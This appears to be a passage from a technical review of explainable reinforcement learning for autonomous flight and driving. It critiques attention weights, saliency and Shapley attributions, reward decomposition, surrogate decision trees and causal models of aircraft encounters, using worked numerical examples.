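Some networks contain an *attention* layer, which calculates a weight for each item in the input, such as each nearby vehicle. The weights are positive and add up to one, and the layer combines the encoded information about the items in those proportions. Reading the weights takes no extra computation, but designers have to include the layer before training.

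A weight measures how much of an item's encoded information enters the mix, not how much the item affects the action. If later layers don't use the information from one vehicle, a weight of 0.9 on that vehicle has no effect on the steering.

Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying the Physics of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, trained a car with PPO to drive on a simulated three-lane motorway, using the positions and speeds of up to six neighbouring vehicles. They examined a network with two attention "heads", which are separate sets of weights. One head's weights reflected the neighbours' positions, while the other's were concentrated on the vehicle ahead. They plotted the weights for a move from the right lane to the middle. The weight on the leading vehicle in the new lane rose to a peak during the manoeuvre, while the weight on the vehicle directly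 ahead fell.

This matches what a careful driver would do, but the attention networks were generally less safe than a comparable network without attention. Over 100 test episodes, they spent a larger share of the time less than one second from a collision. However, the two-head network traveled furthest without crashing.

Wan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention weights count as explanations. They searched for causal links by testing correlations among the weights, and found links between the car and vehicles in the target lane, along with others they considered spurious. Such tests can't show whether moving a vehicle would change the steering, but this is easy to check in a simulator by moving the vehicle.

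### Explaining the value instead of the choice

Suppose a policy has two actions, with Q₁ = 10s and Q₂ = 10s + 1. It always takes the second, whatever the value of s. Yet the gradient of the largest Q-value with respect to s is 10, which makes s appear very important to the choice. In fact, s only changes the expected reward, by the same amount for both actions.

This could explain the last phase of the no-fly-zone flight. As the aircraft approaches the target, the reward for arriving is fewer steps away and so is discounted less, which raises the Q-values of all three actions (turning left, turning right and holding). The distance to the target would then dominate the saliency of the largest Q-value even if it did not affect which way the aircraft turned.

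An input can also determine an action without affecting the reward. Beechey and colleagues describe a junction where the left and right routes are equally long. The direction on a sign determines which way the car turns but contributes nothing to its later reward. Beechey and colleagues therefore distinguish three things an engineer might explain: the policy's behaviour, its actual outcome, and a prediction of that outcome. The gradient of a Q-value helps explain the prediction.

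To explain a choice, the engineer should attribute the chosen action's Q-value minus the alternative's. Here Q₂ − Q₁ = 1 and its gradient is zero, which is correct. With Shapley values, the engineer can subtract one action's scores from the other's, provided both use the same baseline. *Explainable AI for UAV Mobility Management* (2025) describes a drone policy that decides when to switch between mobile-network cells, and uses DeepSHAP to score inputs such as signal strength, altitude and location separately for each action. Subtracting those scores would show why the drone switched cells instead of staying on its current one.

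Which input explains a decision depends on the alternative action it is compared with. In the opposite-heading encounter, the gap might explain why the policy turned right instead of holding, while the intruder's side explains why it turned right instead of left.

A policy trained with PPO has no Q-values to subtract, but the engineer can attribute its action probabilities to the inputs directly. *ReShap* (2026) does this by calculating Shapley values on the policy's output. The Citation controller outputs the control deflection itself, so the engineer can attribute that directly.

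### Scoring an input that never varied

In the no-fly-zone study, the zone's centre is always at (20, 20), yet its saliency is the main evidence that the policy attends to the zone. A single neuron is enough to show why this fails. Let the neuron calculate

z = w·x + u·c + b,

where x is the aircraft's position, c is one coordinate of the zone's centre, and w, u and b are learned. Since c is always 20, setting u = 0 and b = 20 gives exactly the same z on every training flight as setting u = 1 and b = 0. The two networks fly identically. But the saliency of c is |u·∂Q/∂z|, which is zero for one network and may be large for the other. Training gives no reason to prefer either, so the score depends on accidents such as the initial weights.

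The score can still rise near the zone. The factor ∂Q/∂z also appears in the saliency of the aircraft's own position, and it is likely to be large where a small change in position matters a lot. A peak between steps 150 and 200 could therefore appear even if the network had learned nothing about what the zone's coordinates mean. The policy avoids the zone, but it could do so by responding only to the aircraft's own coordinates. If someone moved the zone to (10, 20), the aircraft might well keep curving around empty airspace at (20, 20).

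Shapley values fail in a different way. An input that is constant in the comparison data scores zero however the network uses it, because replacing its value with an identical one changes nothing. In the Citation's sideslip test, the commanded sideslip was always 13°, so its score was always zero for both aileron and rudder. de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen suggested that the controller held the angle without relying on the command. The zero score doesn't support this, because it would have been zero even if the controller had relied on the command.

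Engineers can fix this by varying the input during training, for example by placing the zone somewhere new in each episode, and by calculating scores on equally varied data. They can then move the zone while keeping the aircraft where it is and see whether the action changes. Retraining produces a new policy, and the results apply only to that policy. If retraining is impossible, engineers should mark the input as untested instead of charting a score for it.

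### Comparing with states that no aircraft can reach

Many SHAP calculations fill in missing inputs by drawing each one independently from the data. In the no-fly-zone task, an aircraft at (20, 10) is 10 NM from the target. Drawing only the distance from another moment of the flight might produce an aircraft at (20, 10) that is 35 NM from the target. This state is impossible, so the network was never trained on it and its output there is arbitrary, but the calculation still includes that output in the average. Beechey and colleagues argue that behaviour in such states cannot be interpreted. Gradients have a milder version of the same problem, because the derivative with respect to distance measures the effect of changing the distance while the position stays fixed.

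Beechey and colleagues prefer to fill in missing inputs only from states that agree with the known ones. If the position is known, for example, the filled-in distance to the target must match it. But an unused input can then receive credit because it carries the same information as a used one. If the aircraft only ever flew straight down the centre of the grid, its distance to the target would equal its y-coordinate, and the distance would receive half the credit even if the network used the coordinate and ignored the distance. This method measures how well each input predicts the action, so it is of limited help to an engineer who wants to know which inputs the network uses.

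Another solution is to change an input and use causal knowledge to recalculate whatever depends on it. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, tried this on a real robot arm with an eight-input policy. They specified which inputs affect which others, so that setting a joint angle also changed the gripper's position relative to the lever. While the arm was pushing the lever, ordinary Kernel SHAP gave more credit to the gripper's relative position, and the causal version gave more to the joint angles. Remman and colleagues prefer the causal scores partly because those scores agree better with human intuition, but that is weak evidence about the network. The two versions also measure different things, since the causal one includes the effect that a joint angle has through other inputs. In addition, the software required them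 to include some causal links that they knew might not exist.

The repair is simple for the no-fly-zone policy because the aircraft's position determines its distance from the zone. An engineer can sample a new position and recalculate the distance, or treat the two as a single input with one score. Quantities linked by flight dynamics, such as airspeed and angle of attack, are harder to recalculate by formula. Sampling them together from the same moment of a recorded or simulated flight keeps them consistent. The engineer can then combine them with the remaining inputs and discard any combination the aircraft could not fly.

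## Building a policy whose reasons can be read

An attribution can show that the intruder's offset led to a right turn without showing the expected benefit of turning. Engineers can show that benefit by predicting reward separately for each goal, so that every action has one value for separation and another for route length. They can also write the policy, or an imitation of it, as a decision tree that a person can follow by hand.

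### Splitting the Q-value by goal

*Reward decomposition* relies on the fact that designers usually build a reward by adding up terms, as in the Bluebird project. If R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a), with one term for each goal c, then the Q-value is also a sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a),

where Q_c counts only future reward of type c. The policy still takes the action with the highest total.

Suppose a policy has these values in the opposite-heading encounter:

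| Action | Separation | Route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold heading | −60 | 0 | −60 |
| 10° right | −5 | −4 | −9 |
| 15° right | −2 | −9 | −11 |

The numbers are invented. If a loss of separation gives a reward of −100 and there is no discounting, a value of −60 means a 60% chance of losing separation. The chance is below 100% because a later turn might still prevent the loss.

The policy turns the aircraft 10° right. This turn scores 55 higher on separation than holding course and 4 lower on route length, so separation is the reason the aircraft turns at all. Compared with a 15° turn, it scores 3 lower on separation but 5 higher on route length, so the aircraft doesn't turn further because of route length. "The aircraft turned to keep its distance" therefore explains why it didn't hold course, but not why it didn't turn further.

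### Training the parts so that they add up

Each component's learning target is the reward of type c just received plus γ·Q_c(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The hard part is choosing a′. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways to choose it. The comparison below assumes that the table describes s′, that γ = 1 and that the last step brought no reward.

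Under the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), the target for each component is based on the action that scores best on that component alone. The separation target is −2, from the 15° turn, and the route length target is 0, from holding. The targets add up to −2, although no action in the table has a total score better than −9.

A second method, drSARSA, uses the action the system actually takes during training, which is sometimes random because the system has to explore. If it picks at random 10% of the time, the separation target averages about −6.7 instead of −5. The extra risk comes from exploration, which engineers normally switch off before the policy flies.

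Juozapaitis and colleagues favour a third method, drQ. It finds the action with the highest total, here 10° right, and uses it for every component. The targets are then −5 and −4, which add up to the correct −9. The researchers prove that drQ's components converge to the right values for the best policy if the system stores its values in a table and never stops trying every action in every state.

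The proof does not cover deep networks, and the accuracy test provides little evidence about them. The test used Cliffworld, a grid of cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure that is small enough for exact calculation. The network versions of drQ and drSARSA ended with almost no error, while HRA's error stayed large. But each network had one input per grid cell and no hidden layer, so it was equivalent to a lookup table.

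In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent kept moving right, into a wall, until the episode ended. Its gold component predicted that it could still collect gold after hitting the wall, and its treasure component predicted that it could still take the treasure. No single path matched both predictions. In flight, the same fault could make holding score well because the separation component's prediction relies on a later turn while the route component's prediction relies on there being none.

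### The smallest set of reasons that settles a choice

A reward with ten terms produces ten differences between any two actions, which is too many to read quickly. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list with a *minimal sufficient explanation*. Let Δ_c be the chosen action's advantage over the alternative on goal c, and let d be the total size of the negative Δ_c values. The positive part of the explanation is the smallest set of positive Δ_c values whose sum exceeds d.

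The negative part shows why all of those advantages were necessary. It is the smallest set of disadvantages whose total size exceeds v, where v is the sum of all the advantages in the positive set except the smallest.

For example, suppose one turn beats another by 8 on separation, 6 on avoiding weather and 1 on instructions, but loses by 9 on route length and 2 on fuel. The losses total d = 11. Separation alone does not exceed d, but separation and weather together give 14. Without weather, only 8 would remain, which is less than the route loss of 9. The explanation is therefore that separation and weather together outweighed a longer route. It omits fuel and instructions.

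The explanation depends on how designers divided the reward. If they had scored separation from each of four intruders as its own term, each worth 2, the decision would be the same, but weather would become the largest advantage and the explanation would also need three of the four intruders.

Engineers have found faults by reading component values. Juozapaitis and colleagues applied drQ to Lunar Lander, a simulated rocket landing whose reward includes "shaping" terms that guide learning, such as a penalty for high speed. The trained policy landed safely, but near the landing pad its choices depended mainly on the speed and distance terms and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. A developer who looked only at successful landings would have missed this.

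They also noticed that HRA predicted large positive values for the speed penalty, a reward that can never be positive. They traced the fault to the training software's optimiser, which produced small positive errors that later updates magnified. Any team can repeat this check, because a component made only of penalties should never have a value above zero.

### Separating safety from efficiency in free flight

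*Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the Q-value for an aircraft in "free flight", which chooses its own path without a controller. In the two-dimensional simulation, this aircraft crosses 3 to 25 fixed routes, each carrying one other aircraft. Its nine actions combine three speed commands with three heading commands. The reward is 1 for reaching the target, -1 for a collision, -0.5 for a conflict and -0.0001 for each other step.

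One network learns the value of arriving quickly, and another learns the value of avoiding conflicts and collisions. The software discards every action whose safety value is below the average for that state. It then takes the remaining action with the highest combined value.

In 500 test cases with ten routes, the split policy collided in 2.0% of cases, compared with 11.8% for an ordinary policy with the same inputs. The split policy was less efficient, however. It took 316 steps on average instead of 217, and in 1.8% of cases it failed to arrive within 1,000 steps, which never happened with the ordinary policy.

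The filter on unsafe actions could account for much of the improvement, so it is hard to know how much came from the split. None of the four designs that Wang and colleagues compared appears to have had the split without the filter, or the filter without the split. The filter also removes actions in empty airspace, where all nine safety values are nearly equal but some must still fall below their average. This may explain part of the extra flying time. Because of the filter, the action with the highest total is not always chosen, so an accurate display would have to show which actions were removed.

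Wang and colleagues use two states to illustrate how the policy can be read. In the dangerous state, the efficiency network favoured accelerating to the left, towards the target, while the safety network favoured turning right. The aircraft accelerated straight ahead, a compromise that a pilot could understand.

The safety values are less convincing. The safe state had a value of 0.1352, which is impossible as a prediction because the safety reward is never positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found the same kind of error in Lunar Lander. The dangerous state had a value of −0.0013. In this network design, this value applies to the safest available action, so it would mean that the best manoeuvre leaves about a 0.3% chance of a conflict. Wang and colleagues call the safety value an accurate measure of how safe the surroundings are, but ranking two states correctly is little evidence for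 that. They also did not test the display on pilots or controllers.

Splitting the value also helped an attacker. Wang and colleagues slightly altered the aircraft's inputs when the safety network strongly favoured one action over another. Attacking a quarter of the steps caused as many collisions as attacking all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the internals hidden during operation, which a team would have to reconcile with the access that investigators and authorities need.

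### Air combat and studies with participants

In air combat, developers have used reward decomposition mainly for debugging. *Explainability of AI-driven air combat agent* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2023) groups reward terms by meaning and presents two use cases in which experts and non-experts in AI might evaluate an agent. *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat* (Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues, 2024) applies the method across different tactical situations and reports that it reveals the strengths and weaknesses of an agent's tactics. This helps developers, but a use case cannot show how often a pilot would spot the same weakness. Combat between teams is more complicated because an aircraft's reward also depends on its teammates. *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*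 (Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues, 2025) adapts several explanation techniques to that setting.

The participant studies come from games and other simulations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well 124 non-experts understood an agent that plays a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars showing the component Q-values, saliency maps of the inputs, both, or neither. Only those who saw both understood the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The displays complement each other because the bars show which goal mattered and the maps show which part of the scene influenced it.

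*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports tests in which participants saw component values, summaries of an agent's behaviour, or both, with significant benefits from each. The researchers trained their agents with HRA and checked that it learned about as well as ordinary training in a driving simulation. However, good driving does not show that the component values are correct, and neither does the benefit to participants, since people can benefit from a clear display even when its numbers are wrong.

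### What the components leave out

Like the value estimate V(s), a component value is an expected reward and doesn't show which events produce it. The −5 for separation in the worked table could come from a 5% chance of losing separation or, if the reward also penalizes passing slightly too close, from a small penalty that is certain. Distinguishing the two requires predicting the flight itself.

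The value also does not show when the reward will arrive. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes splitting the prediction by time step instead of by goal. A controller could then see whether the risk is one minute away or five.

*TalkToAgent* (2025) combines both splits and uses a language model to rewrite the reward program so that it returns each part of the reward separately. Engineers can test the rewrite by checking that the parts add up to the original reward at every logged step. They still have to check the labels themselves, since a term called "safety" might include something else.

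The components also inherit any mistake in the reward. Suppose the designers of the worked example should have doubled the separation penalty. With the same predictions, the 10° turn would then score −14 and the 15° turn −13, so the policy would choose the wider turn. (Retraining would probably change the predictions too.) The original table correctly shows that route length decided against the wider turn, but not that the designers gave route length too much weight. A goal that they left out of the reward would not appear in the table.

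### Trees trained on the policy's own decisions

A *decision tree* puts each state through a series of tests that ends at a leaf, which gives an action. To make a surrogate, an engineer records many states and the policy's action in each. Software then builds the tree from the top, choosing at each point the test that best separates the recorded actions.

The four encounters used above to calculate Shapley values are enough for a small example. The intruder's offset was 2 or 8 NM, and the gap was 40 or 80 NM. If the software places each threshold halfway between the recorded values, it produces this tree:

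- If the offset is more than 5 NM, hold.
- Otherwise, if the gap is more than 60 NM, turn 5° right.
- Otherwise, turn 10° right.

The tree matches the policy in all four encounters. But with an offset of 2 NM and a gap of 61 NM, it turns only 5°, and the aircraft pass 4.7 NM apart. A 5° turn keeps the aircraft far enough apart only when the gap is at least about 69 NM. The tree's 60 NM threshold comes from the recorded data, and the network might switch anywhere between 40 and 80 NM.

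More data would narrow that range, but recordings of the network's own flights are not enough if the tree is going to fly. The tree's early mistakes could take the aircraft into states that the network never reached, where the tree has no examples to copy. VIPER, a method that Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama published in 2018, deals with this by repeating a loop:

1. Run the current tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches.
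2. Record what the network would have done in each of those states.
3. Add these examples to the data and fit a new tree.

After several rounds, the engineer keeps the tree that performs best. VIPER also samples a state more often when a mistake there would do more harm, measured as the best Q-value minus the worst. This difference is −9 − (−60) = 51 in the worked table and close to zero in empty airspace, where every action scores about the same. A small tree therefore uses its few leaves on encounters where the choice of action matters.

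A decision tree that tests one input at a time represents some boundaries poorly. For example, whether a 5° turn is enough depends on both the offset and the gap, roughly on whether offset + 0.044 × gap reaches 5 NM. The tree has to approximate this sloping line with a staircase, and each step adds a leaf. Saulières, who counts 17 works on surrogate trees, describes two solutions. Some researchers let each node test a weighted sum of inputs. One such tree needed 1.1% as many parameters as the network it imitated, although a weighted sum is harder to read than a threshold on a single input. Others give the tree more meaningful inputs. If the software supplies the predicted miss distance for a 5° turn, one test of that distance replaces the staircase.

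### Soft trees in simulated air traffic

An ordinary tree sends each state left or right. A *soft decision tree* instead gives each direction a probability. At node k, the probability of going left is

p_k(s) = σ(β·w_k·s),

where w_k contains one learned weight for each input, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the probability changes. Each leaf holds a probability for every action. Small changes to the weights change the output smoothly, so engineers can train a soft tree with the same gradient methods as a neural network.

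In *Exploring online and offline explainability in deep reinforcement learning for aircraft separation*, Guo, Zhou and Wei (2022) fitted soft trees to two networks that keep aircraft apart in BlueSky, an air traffic simulator. Every 12 seconds, each network outputs a command for each aircraft to slow down, speed up or maintain its speed. In the first of two busy test airspaces with crossing routes, the best soft trees chose the same action as one network about 96% of the time, but matched the other less than 79%.

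In one example, the network slowed an aircraft near an intersection, and a tree with three layers of tests reached the same decision. The full tree has seven nodes, each with up to 42 weights, far too many to read in 12 seconds. The operator's display therefore highlights only the input with the largest weight at each node along the path. In this example, the highlighted inputs were the aircraft's distance to its destination, another aircraft's distance to its destination, and the distance between the first aircraft and the one nearest to it.

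The last of these is a sensible reason to slow down, but the first is doubtful. Guo and colleagues say that an aircraft should naturally focus on its goal, but their reward includes only penalties for getting too close and for changing speed, and nothing for arriving. Each aircraft follows a fixed route, so the distance to its destination probably matters because it shows how far along the route the aircraft is.

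A more basic flaw in the display is that it highlights inputs by weight alone, and the weights do not change between decisions. The top node therefore always highlights the same input, the aircraft's distance to its destination, which would appear in every explanation from this tree. An input's contribution to a particular decision is its weight multiplied by its current value. An input with a weight of 2 and a normalised value of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a weight of 1 and a value of 3 contributes 3. Highlighting the input with the larger product would better explain to operators the tree's decision, though not necessarily the network's.

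For certification staff, Guo and colleagues estimated how small changes in aircraft positions and speeds affect the network itself. They also looked for patterns across the traffic and found that in three of four pairs approaching the same intersection, the nearer aircraft accelerated while the other slowed down or kept its speed. In the fourth pair both accelerated, possibly because one had more traffic around it. The rule that the nearer aircraft goes first is easier to remember than any of the trees, and the exception is an obvious case for an engineer to investigate.

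### A graph of states with their risks

In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) combine component values with a readable summary. They start with a trained policy and train two more networks, one to predict its future task reward and the other its future safety violations. Both networks use the policy's own next action, which avoids HRA's contradictory futures. An engineer could do the same for a PPO policy, which has no Q-values to split. But the two predictions can have different discount factors, so a reader shouldn't simply subtract one from the other.

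The software then groups similar states into the nodes of a graph and draws arrows for the actions that lead from one group to another. Each node shows the average task value and average risk of its states. A reader can follow the policy from start to finish and see where the risk rises, which a list of separate decisions would not show.

Shefin and colleagues tested the graphs on simulated agents that steer to a goal past obstacles. The graph for an ordinary agent predicted 63.4% of its actions correctly. The normalised error in the graphs' risk values ranged from 33.2% to 62.8% across the agents tested. Averaging may contribute to this error, since a safe state and a dangerous one in the same group receive the same risk value.

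They also showed explanations to 270 students and online volunteers. Each saw the two values alone, the graph alone, or the graph with the values attached, and answered questions about what the agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct, unprotected agents | Correct, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Two values only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
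| Graph with values | 60.4% | 77.4% |

Shefin and colleagues conclude that combining the graph with values works best, but their evidence supports using the graph more strongly than it supports adding values. Participants did equally well with both graph displays on unprotected agents, and the difference on protected agents was about ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. When participants had to pick the safer of two agents, they did better with the graph alone for one of the protected agents, with 83% choosing correctly compared with 70% when values were added.

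The risk values were more clearly useful to engineers. Shefin and colleagues used them to find the states in which a wrong action would do the most harm, then forced the agent to take bad actions there. At a 50% attack rate, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. They repaired the agent without retraining it by adding a shield. When an action's predicted risk exceeds a limit, the shield replaces it with an action from a separate safety policy. The shield depends on accurate risk predictions, so engineers would need to compare predicted risk with how often violations occur.

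### Flying the tree or flying the network

A decision tree can also be the controller. Saulières counts ten works that train a tree directly, without first training a neural network for it to copy. In one, Silva and colleagues train a soft tree by trial and error and then convert it into an ordinary tree. The conversion simplifies the tests at the nodes and can change the tree's actions, so engineers must test the converted tree again. Saulières reports that these trees performed well compared with a neural network and that participants found them easier to interpret. His example, though, is a tree that balances a pole on a moving cart, a task with only four inputs.

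An engineer can read the three-line tree above and find that it fails in an encounter at 61 NM. If the tree controls the aircraft, this failure is a real hazard, which the engineer can remove by moving the threshold from 60 to 69 NM. If the network controls the aircraft and the tree only explains its decisions, the failure is just a reason to test the network at 61 NM. The network may be safe there, and it may fail at 50 NM, where the tree looks sound.

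There is much less evidence about how much performance would be lost if a decision tree controlled the aircraft. Guo and colleagues left the network in control throughout, and so did Shefin and colleagues, who used a graph. Neither study therefore measured how many losses of separation would occur with the readable version in control. The good results on small control problems may not carry over to an aircraft with five others around it.

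Reward decomposition avoids some of this uncertainty because the component values belong to the policy that flies the aircraft. Their sum determines the action, at least where no filter intervenes, so they can't diverge from the controller as a surrogate can. Wang and colleagues also recorded fewer collisions with this method, though flights took 46% more steps. But the networks that produce the values are still unreadable, so an engineer can't inspect them for a faulty threshold.

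For a task with a few well-chosen inputs, such as predicted miss distances, a team should first try a tree that flies the aircraft directly. The team can run the tree and a network through the same simulated encounters and compare their losses of separation, extra distance and number of instructions. If the network is much safer, flying it may be worth the loss of readability, and a surrogate can then help engineers decide where to test the network. A controller should not have to rely on that surrogate during an encounter unless the software checks at every step that the surrogate and the network recommend the same action.

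## Building a causal model of the flight task

A causal model of the flight is needed to predict how far apart the aircraft will pass if the crew reacts late or the wind changes. A decision tree shows only which turn a policy will choose, and component Q-values show only the expected reward for each goal.

In principle, a causal model of the flight task always exists. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an SCM can represent any RL environment, and *Look Back* (2026) constructs one by rewriting each random step as a fixed function with a noise term among its inputs. But an engineer still has to determine which variables to use and where the arrows go.

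### Variables a pilot would recognise

The best candidates for variables in the causal model are quantities that a pilot can name and an engineer can set in a simulator, such as the intruder's offset, the gap, the heading, the wind and the crew's delay. Pilots understand "severity", but an engineer told to set it to high would not know whether to reduce the offset or the gap, since either can make an encounter severe.

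A network can recognise the concepts pilots use without relying on them to choose its commands. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, simulated a chase aircraft controlled by a PPO policy and flying behind a manoeuvring leader. They took four concepts from US Air Force pilots' vocabulary (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) and trained a second network to reproduce the policy's commands through them. An earlier design recognised the concepts with 91% accuracy for the pursuit pair and 98% for the vertical pair. However, only 50.0% of the measured effect on its commands passed through the concepts that applied at the time, the same share as if the effect were spread evenly over all four. The new design raised this to 94.5%.

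In a separate series of tests, mislabelling 10% of the data undid much of the gain, cutting the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy at recognising the concepts hardly changed. Rountree and colleagues also modelled only the path from concept to command, so the command's effect on the aircraft needs its own equations.

### Drawing the graph and unrolling the loop

The small SCM introduced earlier treated an encounter as one decision. In flight, the offset and the turn affect each other, forming a loop that the usual kind of causal graph cannot contain. Engineers remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy at each time step, so that the offset at one step affects the turn at that step, which affects the offset at a later step.

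For the opposite-heading encounter, let x be the intruder's sideways position relative to the own aircraft, y the gap ahead and ψ the own aircraft's heading. With six-second steps and a speed of 480 knots, each aircraft covers 0.8 NM per step:

- Radar reading: x̂ₜ = xₜ + Eₜ, and likewise for y
- Command: cₜ = π(x̂ₜ, ŷₜ)
- Heading flown: ψₜ = cₜ₋ₖ
- Sideways position: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − 0.8·sin ψₜ + Wₜ
- Gap: yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − 0.8·(1 + cos ψₜ)
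- Miss distance: D = the smallest value of √(xₜ² + yₜ²)

Here E is the radar error, k is the crew's delay in steps, and W is the sideways drift caused by any difference in wind between the two aircraft. If both crews hold a heading, a uniform wind moves both aircraft equally and cancels out.

Most of these arrows follow from geometry or the design of the system. The policy receives radar readings, not true positions, so x has no direct arrow to c. The policy also has no weather input, but a storm could increase both the wind difference and the crew's delay. The storm would then be a hidden common cause, which the engineer should draw even if nobody measured it.

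Physics is less useful for modelling human behaviour. *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data* (2019) describes a fault tree that aviation specialists wrote for aircraft leaving the runway. It connects failures such as an unstable approach to the barriers that should have caught them, and it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a crew not going around after an unstable approach. Not all of the probabilities could be estimated from recorded flight data, and some required a judgement first, such as what counts as excessive speed. Experts also hand-write the graphs that action influence models use to answer "why" questions.

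### Fitting the equations without mistaking severity for harm

The equation for the command needs no fitting because it is the network itself, and the geometry needs none either. Engineers only have to estimate the radar error, the crew's delay and the wind difference, which they can do from recordings.

Estimating the effect of an action from recordings is much riskier. Suppose an analyst has logs of 1,000 encounters. In some, a controller turned the aircraft, and in the others it held the heading. The analyst rates each encounter as severe or mild based on the positions before the decision.

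| Encounters | Turned | Losses of separation | Held | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 1 (1%) | 700 | 14 (2%) |
| All | 280 | 19 (6.8%) | 720 | 24 (3.3%) |

Going by the bottom row, turning doubles the risk. Yet turning has the lower loss rate in both groups. The totals mislead because 64% of the turned encounters were severe, compared with about 3% of the held ones. The *adjustment formula* gives both actions the same mix of encounters:

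P(loss | do(a)) = Σ_z P(loss | a, z) · P(z),

where a is the action and z is the severity. One encounter in five was severe, so the results are

- turning: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%
- holding: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2% = 11.6%.

The formula works only if the analyst has measured every confounder, as *Causal Reasoning in Software Quality Assurance* (2024) notes of adjustment methods in general. Suppose the 20 severe encounters without a turn were those with a thunderstorm to the right, and that the storm's winds also pushed the aircraft together. The storm would then account for part of the 50% loss rate, but the analyst could not tell from the log how much. Adding a column for storms would not fix the estimate, because no aircraft turned into a storm and so there are no data for estimating P(loss | turn, storm). A policy that never acts at random leaves many such gaps in its log.

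Adjusting for the wrong variable is just as harmful. If the analyst rated severity a minute after the decision, many encounters would be rated mild because the turn had succeeded, and adjusting for severity would remove part of the turn's benefit from the estimate.

The formula also treats encounters as separate, although a turn can send an aircraft towards a third one. *ZaliQL* (2016) used a causal graph to identify the smallest set of variables to adjust for when estimating the effect of weather on departure delays from about 105 million US flight records. It similarly treated flights as separate, assuming that weather affecting one did not delay another, which is hard to accept when the same aircraft flies several legs in a day.

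Even without these problems, the small groups would make the 11.6% estimate for holding imprecise. Ten losses in 20 encounters is compatible with a true rate of about 27% to 73%, which puts the adjusted risk of holding between 7% and 16%. Turning still looks safer than holding.

### Intervening in a simulator

A simulator removes the confounding because the analyst chooses the action. The analyst can run each of the 1,000 encounters twice, once turning and once holding, with the same wind and crew delay. Severity then does not influence the choice of action, and no cells are empty. Simulation can also supply cases that recordings lack. *An Application of D-vine Regression for the Identification of Risky Flights* (2022), a study of runway overruns, used simulation because accident data are confidential and ordinary flight recorders seldom capture the extremes.

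Engineers can use the same runs to test the graph, one arrow at a time:

1. Set the heading to 10° right and compare the miss distance with the predicted 5.5 NM.
2. Change only the radar reading while keeping the heading fixed. The miss distance should stay the same, because the reading acts only through the command.
3. Move the intruder but keep the reading fixed. The command should stay the same.

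If the second or third test fails, the graph lacks an arrow. An average error in miles is not enough for the first test. Predicting 5.1 NM when the simulator gives 4.9 NM is a small error, but it misclassifies a loss of separation as a safe pass.

"Setting the heading" has to mean overwriting its value. Kennaway (2015) points out in *When causation does not imply correlation* that pushing on a variable that a controller holds steady only adds another disturbance for the controller to cancel. A simulated gust is therefore a poor test of heading's effects, because the autopilot will return the aircraft to its original heading.

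If the causal model and the simulator share the same equations, they will agree even when both are wrong. The intruder's course, the wind and the radar error are all easy to get wrong. The equations above give the intruder a fixed course. If its crew turned 10° left at the same moment, both aircraft would drift sideways at the same rate and pass 2.0 NM apart, as though neither had turned. A simulator with one uniform wind would hide the effect of W, yet a ten-knot difference in crosswind over the two and a half minutes before they pass could cut 5.5 NM to 5.1. A simulator that gives the policy perfect positions can't show the effect of radar error.

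A simulator cannot be used to answer questions about actions it does not model. Carvell and colleagues observe that most RL research on air traffic control leaves out vertical control. If aircraft in a simulation cannot climb, researchers cannot use it to find out whether climbing would have been better.

A policy can succeed in real flight even if its simulator is wrong. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* reports an error in its simulator's physics that was found only after the policy had intercepted virtual targets in real flight. The policy performed only slightly worse in the corrected simulator. A policy receives new readings at every step, so it can correct for a faulty prediction. An explanation that predicts the rest of a flight from one moment has no new readings to correct it, so an error that the policy tolerates may still make the explanation wrong.

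### Learning the graph from data

*Causal discovery* software tries to find the arrows from recordings. One family of methods is constraint-based, and its standard example is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works by elimination:

1. Connect every pair of variables.
2. Remove the link between any two that are statistically independent, either outright or once other variables are held fixed.
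3. Add arrowheads where the pattern of independence allows only one direction.

For example, a slow crew leaves a smaller gap at the start of the turn, which reduces the miss distance, so delay and miss distance are correlated. But among encounters with the same starting gap, delay provides no further information about miss distance, so PC removes the link between them. PC cannot direct the two remaining links, because a chain running from miss distance back to delay would produce the same pattern. An engineer can direct them by knowing that the delay happens first.

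The direction of the arrows is easier to determine when two variables cause the same effect. Delay and wind difference may be unrelated overall, but among encounters with the same small miss distance, a small wind difference makes a long delay more likely. This pattern fits only a graph with arrows from both delay and wind difference into miss distance.

Greedy equivalence search (GES) is score-based. It starts with no links, adds whichever one most improves a score, and stops when none does. It then removes links for as long as that improves the score. A common choice is

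score = log-likelihood − ½·m·ln n,

where m is the number of fitted parameters and n the number of records. With 1,000 records, a link that needs one more parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.5. GES leaves the same directions undecided as PC does.

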